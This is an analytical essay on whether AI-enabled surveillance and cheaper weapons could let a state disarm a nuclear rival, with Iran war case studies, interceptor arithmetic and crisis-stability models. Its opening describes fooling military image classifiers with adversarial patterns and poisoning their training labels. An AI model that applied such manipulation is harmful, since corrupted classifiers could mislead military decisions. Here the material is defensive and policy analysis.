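The hider can also try to fool a classifier with an adversarial example, an input altered to make a program misclassify it, often in ways a person would barely notice. With a copy of the program, an engineer can calculate how each small part of an image affects the program's output and then change the parts that matter most. A missile crew would have to do this with paint, netting or panels, and the pattern would need to work from many angles, in different light and at whatever resolution the satellite used. The crew's side would probably not have the enemy's program, but patterns that fool one network often fool others trained on similar pictures, so it could experiment on a network of its own, with less certainty of success. Paint would do little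 against radar, so fooling it would require metal reflectors or absorbent material in the right places.

Kallenborn, who was thinking about how to protect American forces, suggests attacking the classifier while its owners are still training it. Hackers could change the labels on the training images, or a government could release manipulated images and hope an enemy collects them. Changing the labels could damage every system trained on the same data, but it requires access to a closely guarded network.

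AI could also generate false radio traffic. A missile unit's transmissions follow recognisable patterns, with routine reports at certain hours, bursts of activity before a move, and particular voices and equipment. A government has years of recordings of its own units and could train a program to imitate them. It could then broadcast the imitations from ordinary trucks to simulate the movements of a nonexistent regiment. The defender has better data for this than the attacker, as it does with recordings of its own coastal waters. False satellite photographs are harder to use because someone would have to insert them into the attacker's data, whereas a false radio signal only has to be broadcast.

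### Whether a hider can trust its countermeasures

The hider cannot easily find out which of these methods work, and may rely for years on a decoy that no longer fools the attacker. Its engineers can test a decoy against their own radar, but not against a secret American one. Bracken points out that during the Cold War each side could count the other's missiles from satellite photographs, with some difficulty, but a photograph of a data centre shows nothing about the algorithms inside. The attacker also has good reason to keep any success secret because, as Kallenborn observes, a state that learned how its enemy was collecting information would change its behaviour.

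This is a good argument against relying on any one countermeasure. It applies most strongly to those that depend on the details of a secret program, such as adversarial patterns, and less to those that depend on physics or orbits. A state with its own tracking radars and telescopes can see when foreign satellites pass overhead, even if it does not know how good their sensors are. It can also be fairly confident that they cannot see a launcher inside a tunnel or locate a silent radio. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), a talk at Stanford University, MacDonald argued that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep mobile missiles survivable today, and that earlier work had underestimated the missiles' survivability by assuming that launchers would move carelessly. Timing movements to gaps in satellite coverage will become less useful if the United States fills those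 gaps with dozens of radar satellites. Crews would then have to rely more on tunnels, decoys and jamming, which they know less about.

The attacker has a similar problem. It can check a report by looking again, but the other side will not tell it how many launchers it has missed. It might detect 200 vehicles in a country believed to have 200 launchers, and the total would match what it expected even if 30 of the vehicles were decoys and 30 launchers were hidden in tunnels.

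## From known locations to a disarming strike

Even a complete and correct list of an enemy's weapon locations would start to go out of date as soon as the attacker launched its missiles. The attacker would have to hit nearly everything at about the same time, with little chance to find out what it had missed and try again. It would also need a way to stop any missiles the enemy managed to fire.

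### Between launch and impact

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Assuming for illustration that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 45 warheads to cover that area. Targeting 100 launchers this way would take 4,500 warheads, more than the American stockpile. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 10 minutes, and the attacker would then need only about five warheads per launcher, or 500 in all. Heavy vehicles cannot go everywhere, so the real numbers could be lower.

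The attacker could instead keep watching each launcher and send new coordinates to the weapon in flight. Aircraft and cruise missiles can accept such corrections, but a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. An ordinary ballistic warhead is much faster but cannot steer once the missile has released it. The attacker would need manoeuvring warheads, and sensors that tracked the launcher throughout the flight. A missile submarine moving quietly covers only about 5 kilometres in half an hour, but an attack submarine following it would have to receive the order to fire at the right moment, while submerged and without revealing its position.

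Timing is also a problem for the attacker. If it launches all its weapons at once, those from nearby submarines land about 20 minutes before those from another continent, and the first explosions warn the forces not yet hit. If it delays the faster weapons so that all of them land together, the enemy's satellites have up to half an hour to detect the slower ones. Either way, an enemy that launches on warning may fire its silo missiles before they are hit.

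The attacker would then have only minutes to judge, despite dust, smoke and damaged communications, which targets it had destroyed. It could avoid waiting by aiming two weapons at each target from the start. If each weapon has a 90 per cent chance of success and their failures are unrelated, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, but the second weapon adds nothing if both are aimed at a decoy.

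### The odds of destroying everything

If an attacker has the same chance *p* of destroying each of *n* targets, and the results are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 95 per cent chance against each of ten submarines, it has a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. With a 99 per cent chance against each of 100 mobile launchers, it has a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Against a country with both forces, the chance falls to 22 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

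Even 99 per cent is hard to achieve, because destroying one launcher takes four steps. The attacker has to find the launcher, still know where it is when the weapon arrives, have a weapon that works, and land it close enough to destroy the launcher. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying any one launcher is about 92 per cent, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 3 in 10,000.

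Errors that affect many targets at once also change the odds of a successful disarming strike. Suppose the defender has one type of decoy that has a 5 per cent chance of fooling the attacker's sensors and saves 20 of the 100 launchers if it does.

| Sources of error | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance that 20 or more survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 99% success per launcher | 1 | 37% | Practically zero |
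| The decoy alone | 1 | 95% | 5% |
| Independent errors and the decoy | 2 | 35% | 5% |

The decoy alone leaves the same average number of survivors as the independent errors, and gives the attacker a much better chance of complete success. But it creates a one in 20 chance that 20 launchers survive, each with at least one nuclear warhead. Both errors together are the most realistic case, since an attacker that had measured its 99 per cent figure in trials would not have tested against a decoy it had never seen. It would expect a few survivors at worst, because its calculations would leave out the larger failure.

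### Wartime hunts for missile launchers

Attackers have hunted mobile missiles in three recent wars, each time with control of the air.

| War | Launcher losses claimed during the war | Other evidence | Ballistic missiles fired | Control of the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | About 100 | No confirmed loss to aircraft | 88 | American-led coalition |
| Iran, June 2025 | Half to two-thirds | No independent public count | 550–570 | Israel |
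| Iran, February–April 2026 | 60–80% | US estimates of 25–50% | More than 1,400 | United States and Israel |

In 1991, before modern image classifiers existed, aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. The crews may have hit decoys or trucks that looked like launchers. Their patrols may have slowed Iraq's launches but did not stop them.

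Israel had much better sensors and weapons in its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. *Ballistic Missile Launchers* (Atashjameh, 2025) reports that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed to have destroyed more than half of Iran's launchers, while military officials put the figure at about two-thirds. Iran's fire fell sharply after 17 June but continued until the last day, when the Israeli military thought about 100 launchers remained, according to *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (2025) by JINSA, a Washington institute that promotes military ties between the United States and Israel. The total of 550–570 missiles comes from FDD's Long War Journal (2026).

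By the start of the next war, eight months later, Israel estimated that Iran had about 470 launchers. If both estimates are right and cover the same types, Iran had more than quadrupled its force. Atashjameh attributes this to Iran's use of ordinary commercial trucks and trailers, with parts from many separate sites, which lets it replace launchers quickly. Israel may also have destroyed fewer in 2025 than it thought.

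The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and fought until a ceasefire on 8 April. This Is Beirut's *Operation Roaring Lion's Impact* gives the Israeli military's figures of more than 8,500 sorties and 18,000 munitions. *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that the two countries claimed in the first week to have destroyed 75 per cent of Iran's launchers. Later in March, Israel said it had destroyed or disabled about 60 per cent of Iran's 470 launchers, according to QOSHE's copy of the Times of Israel report *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers*.

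Much of the later disagreement came from how each side counted buried launchers. In early April, CNN's Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that American intelligence thought about half of Iran's launchers were intact. Israeli officials put the figure at 20 to 25 per cent, but they left out launchers trapped in caves and tunnels, some of which the American count may have included. Two of CNN's sources also said that Iran had managed to fire its launchers and move them before its enemies could track them.

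A trapped launcher cannot fire, but its crew may later dig it out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reported in May that American agencies thought Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. Another report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, from the Washington Post, put the share of launchers at 75 per cent. The April and May estimates could both have been right if Iran reopened its tunnels during the ceasefire.

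The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington institute that favours further strikes, disputes the higher figures. FDD's *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) estimates that Iran lost about half its launchers and a third to half of its ballistic missiles. FDD points out that nobody has a reliable pre-war total and that the New York Times figure combined ballistic and cruise missiles. The American commander in the region called the press reports "not accurate" but gave no number. Even by FDD's estimate, a nuclear-armed country that suffered the same losses would keep half to two-thirds of its ballistic missiles.

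The attackers also had trouble confirming what they had destroyed. Nearly a month into the war, the United States could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles, according to Arab News' *US can only confirm a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed* (2026), a Reuters report. It believed another third were damaged, destroyed or buried. In November 2026, American agencies still estimated, with low confidence, that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026).

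Some launchers survived because American forces were short of suitable bombs. The New York Times reported that planners had few that could penetrate deep tunnels and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea, so they mostly tried to seal the entrances. The campaign therefore does not show how many launchers the United States could have destroyed with more of these bombs.

AI's contribution is hard to isolate. The Associated Press reported in June 2025 that Israel had used AI to sift intelligence when choosing targets, but the public estimates of launcher losses in both Iranian wars do not separate the effect of AI from that of drones, aircraft and informants. The estimates measure the results of launcher hunting as a whole, with whatever AI the attackers were using.

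### Why Russia and China are harder targets

Russia has about ten times Iran's land area, and China about six times. More important, Iran's enemies could keep aircraft and drones over the country for weeks and bomb a launcher within minutes of seeing it. Over Russia or China, an attacker would first have to break through dense air defences, which would take time and give the nuclear forces a warning and a reason to disperse. A surprise attack would have to rely mainly on satellites, which find launchers less often than aircraft overhead, and on long-range missiles, which take longer to hit them.

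Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so its enemies could tolerate having more than a thousand missiles fired at them. Its launchers had to come into the open and fire repeatedly, and each launch showed its enemies where to look, whereas a nuclear launcher has to fire only once.

Other differences would favor a nuclear attacker. Launchers for intercontinental missiles are larger and rarer than Iran's converted trucks, and harder to replace in wartime. A nuclear attacker could also use far more powerful weapons against tunnels than the United States used in Iran. The Iranian percentages are therefore not a basis for predicting how many Russian or Chinese launchers would survive. They do show that an attacker with nearly every conventional advantage could not find and destroy a whole mobile force in 40 days. A disarming strike would have to do so in less than an hour.

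### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks it had smuggled close to the bases. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that Ukraine had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10.

Some of these aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, so the attack damaged part of Russia's nuclear force. But the aircraft were parked in the open at well-known bases, where commercial satellites could photograph them. Ukraine's security service said that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their radio signal. This helped the drones reach visible, stationary targets, but did not involve searching for hidden ones. The attack did not hit Russia's silos, mobile missiles or submarines.

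The attack is more relevant to nuclear weapons that have not left their bases. A drone launched from a few kilometres away evades long-range warning radars and could reach a garage full of mobile launchers as easily as a parked bomber. The obvious protections are stronger shelters, better guards and earlier dispersal, none of which requires a state to hide from satellites.

### AI-accelerated weapons development

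The most ambitious argument that a disarming strike could become possible depends on lower costs rather than a better classifier. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay for AI Frontiers, argues that a country with a large AI lead could make all the necessary weapons and sensors cheap at once. He accepts that a successful strike has to meet six demanding requirements: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, stop the surviving missiles, and overcome the political taboo on using nuclear weapons. In his view, meeting them all together has been too expensive, but not physically impossible.

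Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. An attacker could then build large fleets of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors faster than its rival could respond. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands. His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country with a large enough lead could do this in two to five years.

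The longer essay also identifies peacetime as the best time to attack, because Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons and many of their submarines in port. A surprise attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. With three at sea and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be 86 per cent. This argument is serious because the attacker would avoid most of the search on land. But the attacker would have to prepare for years without causing an alert, and then choose to start a nuclear war in peacetime.

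Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which launch satellites, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales and administration for 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent covers the direct costs of their products and services. If AI eliminated spending in both of the first two categories, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require direct costs to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent.

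He replies that direct costs also include a lot of engineering, and that many components are expensive only because suppliers make so few. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. This is plausible for electronics, but less so for rocket fuel, test firings and factory work. In his missile defence example, the price of an interceptor also falls much further than he forecasts. It drops a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the enemy's missile still costs $1 million. A tenfold cut would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile.

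AI has improved so quickly at software and mathematics that automated design may arrive well before the mid-2030s. Physical testing will probably limit progress more than design does. Pimpale concedes in the longer essay that research stops speeding up once people cannot run experiments fast enough. Developers have to test interceptors in flight against realistic targets, and they have to test drones meant to follow Russian submarines on submarines whose crews will not cooperate.

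Cheaper satellites would make mobile launchers easier to follow, but they would not remove the physical limits on detecting a deep submarine by radar or laser. Pimpale relies on satellites for occasional sightings of submarines and on underwater drones to maintain contact, so his argument about submarines depends on whether AI can help design a drone that follows them quietly.

Smaller warheads also make it harder to hit a moving target. The distance at which blast destroys a vehicle grows roughly with the cube root of the explosion's energy. A warhead with a thousandth of the energy would therefore destroy vehicles only a tenth as far away and cover a hundredth of the area. Covering the area a launcher could reach in 30 minutes would take about 4,500 such warheads instead of 45, so the low-casualty version of the plan needs almost perfect tracking.

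### Missile defence after a first strike

Missile defence matters to an attacker because it has to stop only what the first strike misses. Galileo, in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, argues that precise conventional weapons and missile defence together reduce the margin of survival on which deterrence depends. This is arithmetically correct, but the United States has too few interceptors to stop many warheads. It has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 96 per cent, but would use up the supply on 11 warheads, while one surviving submarine could carry 80. Assuming no decoys and independent failures, the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 per cent.

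Pimpale therefore proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before the warheads separate. The Trump administration's Golden Dome programme includes a version of this idea. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026), a Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) report, estimates how many interceptors several such systems would need.

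Satellites keep moving, so most of them are on the wrong side of the Earth when a missile rises. In simplified form, the model gives the number of interceptors as

*N* = *n* × 4*R*² sin *L* / (*vt* + *r*)²

where *n* is the number of missiles launched together, *R* is the Earth's radius, *L* is the most northerly latitude that the system has to cover and *r* is the radius of the launch area. The interceptor flies at speed *v* for a time *t*, which is the missile's burn time minus the time needed to detect it and release the interceptor.

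China's densest silo field, near Hami, has 110 silos. Lair and colleagues assume that its missiles burn for 190 seconds. If detection and release take 30 seconds, an interceptor has 160 seconds to fly and, at 4 kilometres a second, can reach 640 kilometres. The system then needs about 248 interceptors in orbit for every missile to have one within range.

| Interceptor speed | Time before release | Interceptors needed | Initial cost | Replacement cost per year |
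|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 km/s | 15 seconds | 5,950 | $143 billion | $29 billion |
| 6 km/s | 30 seconds | 12,452 | $112 billion | $22 billion |
| 4 km/s | 15 seconds | 22,985 | $99 billion | $20 billion |
| 4 km/s | 30 seconds | 27,319 | $118 billion | $24 billion |
| 4 km/s | 45 seconds | 33,007 | $142 billion | $28 billion |

These numbers are based on one interceptor per missile, so any miss lets a missile through. Using two per missile would double the numbers. The costs are based on $1.3 million per interceptor, which Lair and colleagues consider extremely low. A proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton works out at nearly $12 million each, including development, so the $1.3 million figure already includes a saving about as large as the one Pimpale expects from AI.

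Launching the satellites accounts for most of the rest. In the 30-second case at 4 kilometres a second, the interceptors cost about $36 billion and the launches about $82 billion, so most of the cost would remain even if the interceptors were free. But launch prices could fall. SpaceX reportedly spends as little as $15 million on a launch that it sells for $74 million. If launches were priced at that internal cost and interceptors cost a tenth as much, the same system would cost about $20 billion. A rich country could afford that, so expense alone does not refute Pimpale's argument.

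The system could also be smaller if the first strike destroyed most of the silos. Stopping ten surviving missiles would take about 2,500 interceptors instead of 27,319. But if China launched on warning, the system would have to stop all 110 missiles, so the attacker could safely build the smaller system only if it was sure it could prevent that launch.

Production is a tighter constraint than money. About a fifth of the satellites would fall out of orbit or fail each year, so maintaining 27,319 would require about 5,500 new interceptors a year. Lockheed Martin makes about 650 Patriot interceptors a year and hopes to reach 2,000, but officials told the New York Times that rocket motor production cannot grow as fast as the government wants. In the 2026 war, the United States fired more than 1,300 Patriots and about ten times as many Tomahawk cruise missiles as it buys in a year. SpaceX, with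 about 10,500 Starlinks in orbit, has shown that a company can mass-produce satellites, but interceptors would also need powerful rocket motors and sensors that can guide them into a missile.

A rival would see the system being built, since the satellites, at 715 kilograms each, would fill about 1,100 Falcon 9 rockets. The attacker might disguise their purpose, as Pimpale suggests for weapons hidden among orbiting data centres, but it could not hide the launches. The rival could use the time to build missiles that burn out faster. Lair and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin's estimate that a missile with a 100-second burn would need to be only about 5 per cent heavier. By the formula, the attacker would need about 130,000 interceptors to counter 110 such missiles. Russia and China could also blind the satellites with lasers or shoot some of them down to open a gap. Pimpale replies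 that the side with better AI would adapt faster, but a simple change to the rival's missiles can force the attacker to rebuild a fleet in orbit.

Deciding faster is one of the cheaper ways to reduce the number of interceptors the system needs. With interceptors that travel at 4 kilometres a second, cutting the time before release from 45 seconds to 15 reduces the number needed by about 10,000 and saves $43 billion. Lair and colleagues warn that this would leave practically no time for a human decision, and that the system might attack a peaceful space launch or waste interceptors on cheap rockets built to look like missiles.

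## How belief in vulnerability changes a crisis

On present evidence, no government could be confident of disarming Russia or China. But leaders in a crisis act on estimates that may be wrong. If two rival governments both think that whoever strikes first will suffer less, then the more each suspects the other of planning to attack, the more reason it has to attack first. A crisis is stable when neither side would gain by striking first. Leaders' belief that sensors have improved could weaken that stability even if the sensors did not work.

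### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling gave this problem its standard form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which includes the paper, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

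Schelling at first could not confirm the intuition that a small suspicion grows as it passes back and forth between two rational players. In his example, each player scores 1 if there is no war. A player who achieves surprise scores 0.5 and the victim −0.5, and both score 0 if they attack together. Each also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. Both attack once the chance exceeds 50 per cent for either player, but below that level, fear of the other side's fear does not make either player more likely to attack.

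Schelling found the spiral when he gave each side in his model a fallible warning system. As with sonar, a more sensitive setting misses fewer real attacks but produces more false alarms, and a false alarm can start a war. A worried government chooses a more sensitive setting, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then becomes more worried and does the same. The process settles down only if the two sides' rates of response (how much each changes per unit of change in the other) multiply to less than one.

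Suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking regardless of what it expects from the other, and adds to that half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both settle at 4 per cent. If each adds nine-tenths instead of half, both settle at 20 per cent. A better classifier would usually help, because it gives fewer false alarms at the same sensitivity. But Schelling warned that some improvements in warning could lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

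### When attacking looks better than waiting

A simpler model shows how vulnerability affects the decision. Striking first costs a government *F*, mainly through retaliation. If the enemy strikes first, the cost is *S*. Peace costs nothing. When the enemy will strike with probability *p*, waiting has an expected cost of *pS*, so attacking looks better when

*p* > *F*/*S*

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). The threshold depends heavily on how much retaliation the attacker expects. If a government regards any nuclear retaliation as just as bad as suffering a first strike, *F*/*S* is the chance that its attack would leave the enemy able to retaliate.

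| *F*/*S* | Attacking looks better if the chance of an enemy strike is above | Chance of complete success that gives this ratio, if any retaliation is as bad as a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% |

If the ratio were 0.95, a government would have to be almost certain that an attack was coming, while at 0.1 an ambiguous radar warning might be enough. A 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100 mobile launchers, as in the earlier example, would give a ratio of 0.63.

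A government willing to accept some retaliation to avoid more would have a lower ratio, but perhaps not much lower, because damage does not rise in proportion to the number of warheads. If tens or low hundreds of warheads can ruin a society, as Glaser estimates, destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal would reduce the damage by far less than 90 per cent.

*F* depends on how much of the enemy's force would survive, not on how well the attacker's own forces can hide. A government that cannot disarm its enemy therefore gains little by striking first, even if its own missiles are exposed. That exposure mainly lowers the enemy's threshold for striking first, which gives the government more reason to expect an attack.

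Ellsberg used a version of this reasoning against a proposal to base American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy the missiles in a surprise attack, so they would add little to Soviet losses if the Soviet Union struck first, but they would do great damage if the United States did. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the Soviet *F* stayed at 80 while *S* rose from 100 to 160, the Soviet threshold would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. A satellite network that could guide a first strike but would not survive one would have a similar effect on the country it watched.

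The model leaves out a good deal, including any harm a government suffers while neither side uses nuclear weapons. The government may be losing a conventional war or facing a humiliating settlement. If that harm is *W*, the threshold becomes (*F* − *W*)/(*S* − *W*). With *F* at 50, *S* at 100 and *W* at 20, the threshold falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent.

It also omits the option of backing down. With the same *F* and *S*, and a 60 per cent chance of an enemy strike, the expected loss is 50 from attacking and 60 from waiting. A concession that involves a loss of 20 and reduces the chance of an enemy strike to 5 per cent has a total expected loss of about 25, which is lower than either.

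Finally, the model assigns a number to the horror of losing even one city and assumes that leaders will weigh it against other numbers. Some leaders would refuse to start a nuclear war at any value of *p*. Others might act on impulse, or lose control of subordinates who attack without orders. Ellsberg acknowledged such limits and offered his framework only as "a machine for asking useful questions".

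### Four combinations of truth and belief

Leaders act on the *F* and *S* they believe in, which may differ from the real ones.

| | Leaders think the forces are findable | Leaders think the forces are safe |
|---|---|---|
| The forces are findable | Striking first could really limit damage. The owner has good reason to be alarmed, and the enemy has good reason to be tempted. | The crisis may stay calm, but the owner takes no precautions. The danger grows if the enemy secretly knows better, or if the owner finds out in the middle of the crisis. |
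| The forces are safe | The owner takes risks to escape a danger that does not exist. An enemy with the same belief may launch an attack that fails. | Neither side sees an advantage in striking first. |

The two governments can also disagree about whether a force is vulnerable. In 1978, USS *Batfish* trailed a Soviet submarine whose crew apparently thought they were hidden, while American commanders knew where the submarine was. This gave the United States an advantage without alarming the Soviet crew. The situation would have been most dangerous if American leaders had been looking for a chance to attack.

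Public evidence puts the American, Russian and Chinese forces in the bottom row. Their leaders' beliefs are harder to establish. In 2022 Russia and China jointly complained about "disarming strikes". The complaint may reflect real fear, but it concerned missile defence and precision weapons more than sensors, and governments also make such complaints for diplomatic effect.

### Why secrecy protects a false belief

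A government that wrongly thinks its rival can find its nuclear forces cannot easily learn that they are safe. The rival could say that it is unable to track them, but a rival that could track them would say the same. If the government thought there was a 30 per cent chance that its rival could find its submarines, and expected a denial either way, the denial would leave its estimate at 30 per cent.

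A demonstration would not help much. The rival could open one sonar system to inspection and show that it had failed to find anything, but it might be hiding a better one. Inspection would also reveal technical details that help submarines avoid detection. The rival may not want to remove the fear anyway, because a state that seems able to disarm its opponent may get better terms in a crisis, whether or not it can. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* identifies a related problem with computer attacks on nuclear command systems, which give states rational reasons to misrepresent the balance of power.

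Systems built for other purposes can cause the same fear. The United States and China are launching large satellite networks mainly to support conventional forces, and Fetter and Sankaran warn that these networks could make each side worry about its nuclear forces. A satellite that tracks ships and trucks for a conventional war might also be able to track missile launchers, and the country being watched cannot inspect the satellite's software.

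### An attacker's overconfidence

An attacker can be wrong in the opposite direction. If its planners wrongly think they can find every launcher, they will underestimate *F*, and the threshold for attacking will seem lower than it is. Suppose they trust a system as overconfident as the targeting program in the US Air Force test, and put their chance of complete success at 90 per cent when it is really 25 per cent. If they consider any retaliation as bad as suffering a first strike, they will estimate *F*/*S* at 0.1 when it is really 0.75.

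In a crisis where *p* is 30 per cent and *S* is 100, they would expect to lose 10 by attacking and 30 by waiting. Attacking would actually lose them 75, so the mistake would make attacking look clearly better than waiting when it is much worse.

An attacker's overconfidence that it can disarm its enemy may matter as much as a defender's fear, and in the simple model it matters more. Fear raises the defender's estimate of *p*, but the defender still has little reason to strike if it cannot disarm its enemy. Overconfidence directly lowers the attacker's threshold for striking. The attacker is also unlikely to discover its error in time, because only an actual strike would fully test its ability to disarm the enemy.

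### Watching forces leave their bases

When a crisis begins, a government may send its mobile launchers out of their known garages and its missile submarines out of port. This makes them much harder to destroy, but an enemy watching them leave knows its best chance to attack is about to disappear.

In a hypothetical force, 100 launchers leave their garages at a rate of ten an hour. An attacker can destroy every launcher still in its garage but only one in ten of those that have left. Nine launchers would survive if the attack landed after one hour, 36 after four hours, and 90 after ten. A missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive gives five more launchers time to leave.

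Frequent surveillance lets an attacker use this window. A satellite network that photographs the base every four hours might not reveal the movement until 40 launchers had gone. With a picture every 48 minutes, the attacker would know by the time eight had gone. It could learn from the more frequent pictures that it had a few hours left, even if they didn't let it follow launchers across the countryside.

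An attack can look attractive when the opportunity for it is about to pass, even if the immediate danger is below the threshold. Suppose attacking would bring a loss of 10 now and 90 after the launchers have dispersed, while an enemy first strike would bring a loss of 100. The attacker thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy will strike in the next few hours and, if it does not, a 30 per cent chance that it will strike later. The expected loss from waiting is then 5 from an immediate strike plus 28.5 from a later one, or 33.5 in all. Attacking now looks better because the loss is only 10, even though the immediate risk is half the 10 per cent threshold.

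The attacker may misjudge the later risk. Launchers leave their garages both to prepare for an attack and to escape one, and the two movements can look the same from orbit. The owner must therefore either disperse its forces early and alarm its enemy, or wait and leave them exposed.

### When conventional submarine hunting looks nuclear

A war can also become nuclear without either side planning it, which specialists call inadvertent escalation. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to sink Chinese attack submarines because they threaten its ships. But some of them might be guarding missile submarines in a bastion, and sinking those attack submarines would also be a sensible first step towards destroying the missile submarines.

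American commanders might also cut cables or destroy seabed sensors to protect their own submarines, and those sensors may be part of the network that protects China's nuclear force. An American captain who hears a faint contact at short range may have to fire before identifying the kind of submarine. Better acoustic recognition could help the captain avoid sinking a missile submarine by mistake, but China's leaders could not rely on that.

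Suppose a country's leaders enter a war with the United States thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that it is deliberately hunting their missile submarines. They think a deliberate hunt would have a 60 per cent chance of sinking at least one in the first month, while ordinary fighting would have a 15 per cent chance of sinking one by accident. If they lose a missile submarine that month, their estimate that the hunt is deliberate should rise from 10 to about 31 per cent. Losing communications would make the problem worse, because a submarine that has stopped reporting may be sunk or merely hiding.

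Even then, China would gain little from an all-out first strike, since it could not disarm the United States. More plausible responses include putting its remaining forces on alert, giving commanders more freedom to launch, or using a few nuclear weapons to force the United States to stop. Each could lead to a larger war.

The attacker may also misjudge how its enemy will respond to conventional attacks on nuclear forces. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in the *Introduction* to a set of essays on emerging technologies, warn that an attacker might expect its enemy to hesitate before answering such an attack with nuclear weapons. That expectation lowers the attacker's estimate of *F* even if many of the enemy's weapons would survive. If the enemy does not hesitate, the attacker will have started a nuclear war while trying to avoid one.

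### Small arsenals, uncertainty and reassurance

The optimistic view of small arsenals is that even a few surviving weapons are enough to prevent an attack. The table of thresholds partly supports this view. If any retaliation is intolerable, an attacker needs a 90 per cent chance of complete success before its ratio falls to 0.1, a far higher chance than it could expect against a large mobile force.

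The argument is strongest in peacetime, when the alternative to attacking is peace. A leader convinced that the enemy is about to launch its missiles expects that holding back will be at least as bad as suffering retaliation. When *p* is close to 1, attacking can look better even if *F*/*S* is 0.95. Small arsenals therefore protect well against a calculated attack but less well against a panicked one.

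Edward Geist, who studies AI and nuclear strategy at RAND, argues that uncertainty makes leaders cautious, because a leader who cannot tell whether a strike would work has good reason not to order it. This is persuasive when applied to a would-be attacker, because doubts about its sensors or about enemy decoys raise *F*. It is less reassuring when applied to a government unsure whether an attack has already begun, because the same uncertainty affects its estimate of *p*.

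Better surveillance could reduce that second kind of uncertainty. Schelling discussed President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal, which would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other from the air. He thought it important for a country not planning an attack to let its enemy see this. He suggested that a country might also benefit from visibly giving up some of its ability to attack by surprise, or from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Trinkunas and Lin similarly argue that satellites can give leaders more time to understand a crisis, and that machine learning can help them separate real signals from noise.

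Surveillance can calm a crisis or tempt a country to attack, depending on what it reveals. A satellite picture showing launchers in their garages, with no fuel trucks or escorts nearby, is good evidence that no attack is coming, but it also shows the enemy where the launchers are. The most stabilizing sensors would show whether a force was preparing to attack without making it easier to destroy. That is possible if the launchers would be hard to follow once they left, or if enough other weapons would survive.

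### Wargames, laboratory games and surveys

Three experiments bear on these arguments, though none isolates the effect of leaders' belief that hidden forces would survive. The most relevant is a wargame about attacks on nuclear command systems, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Its 580 players, about 71 per cent of them American, included experts and students. They played in 115 teams at military colleges, universities and other sites in several countries.

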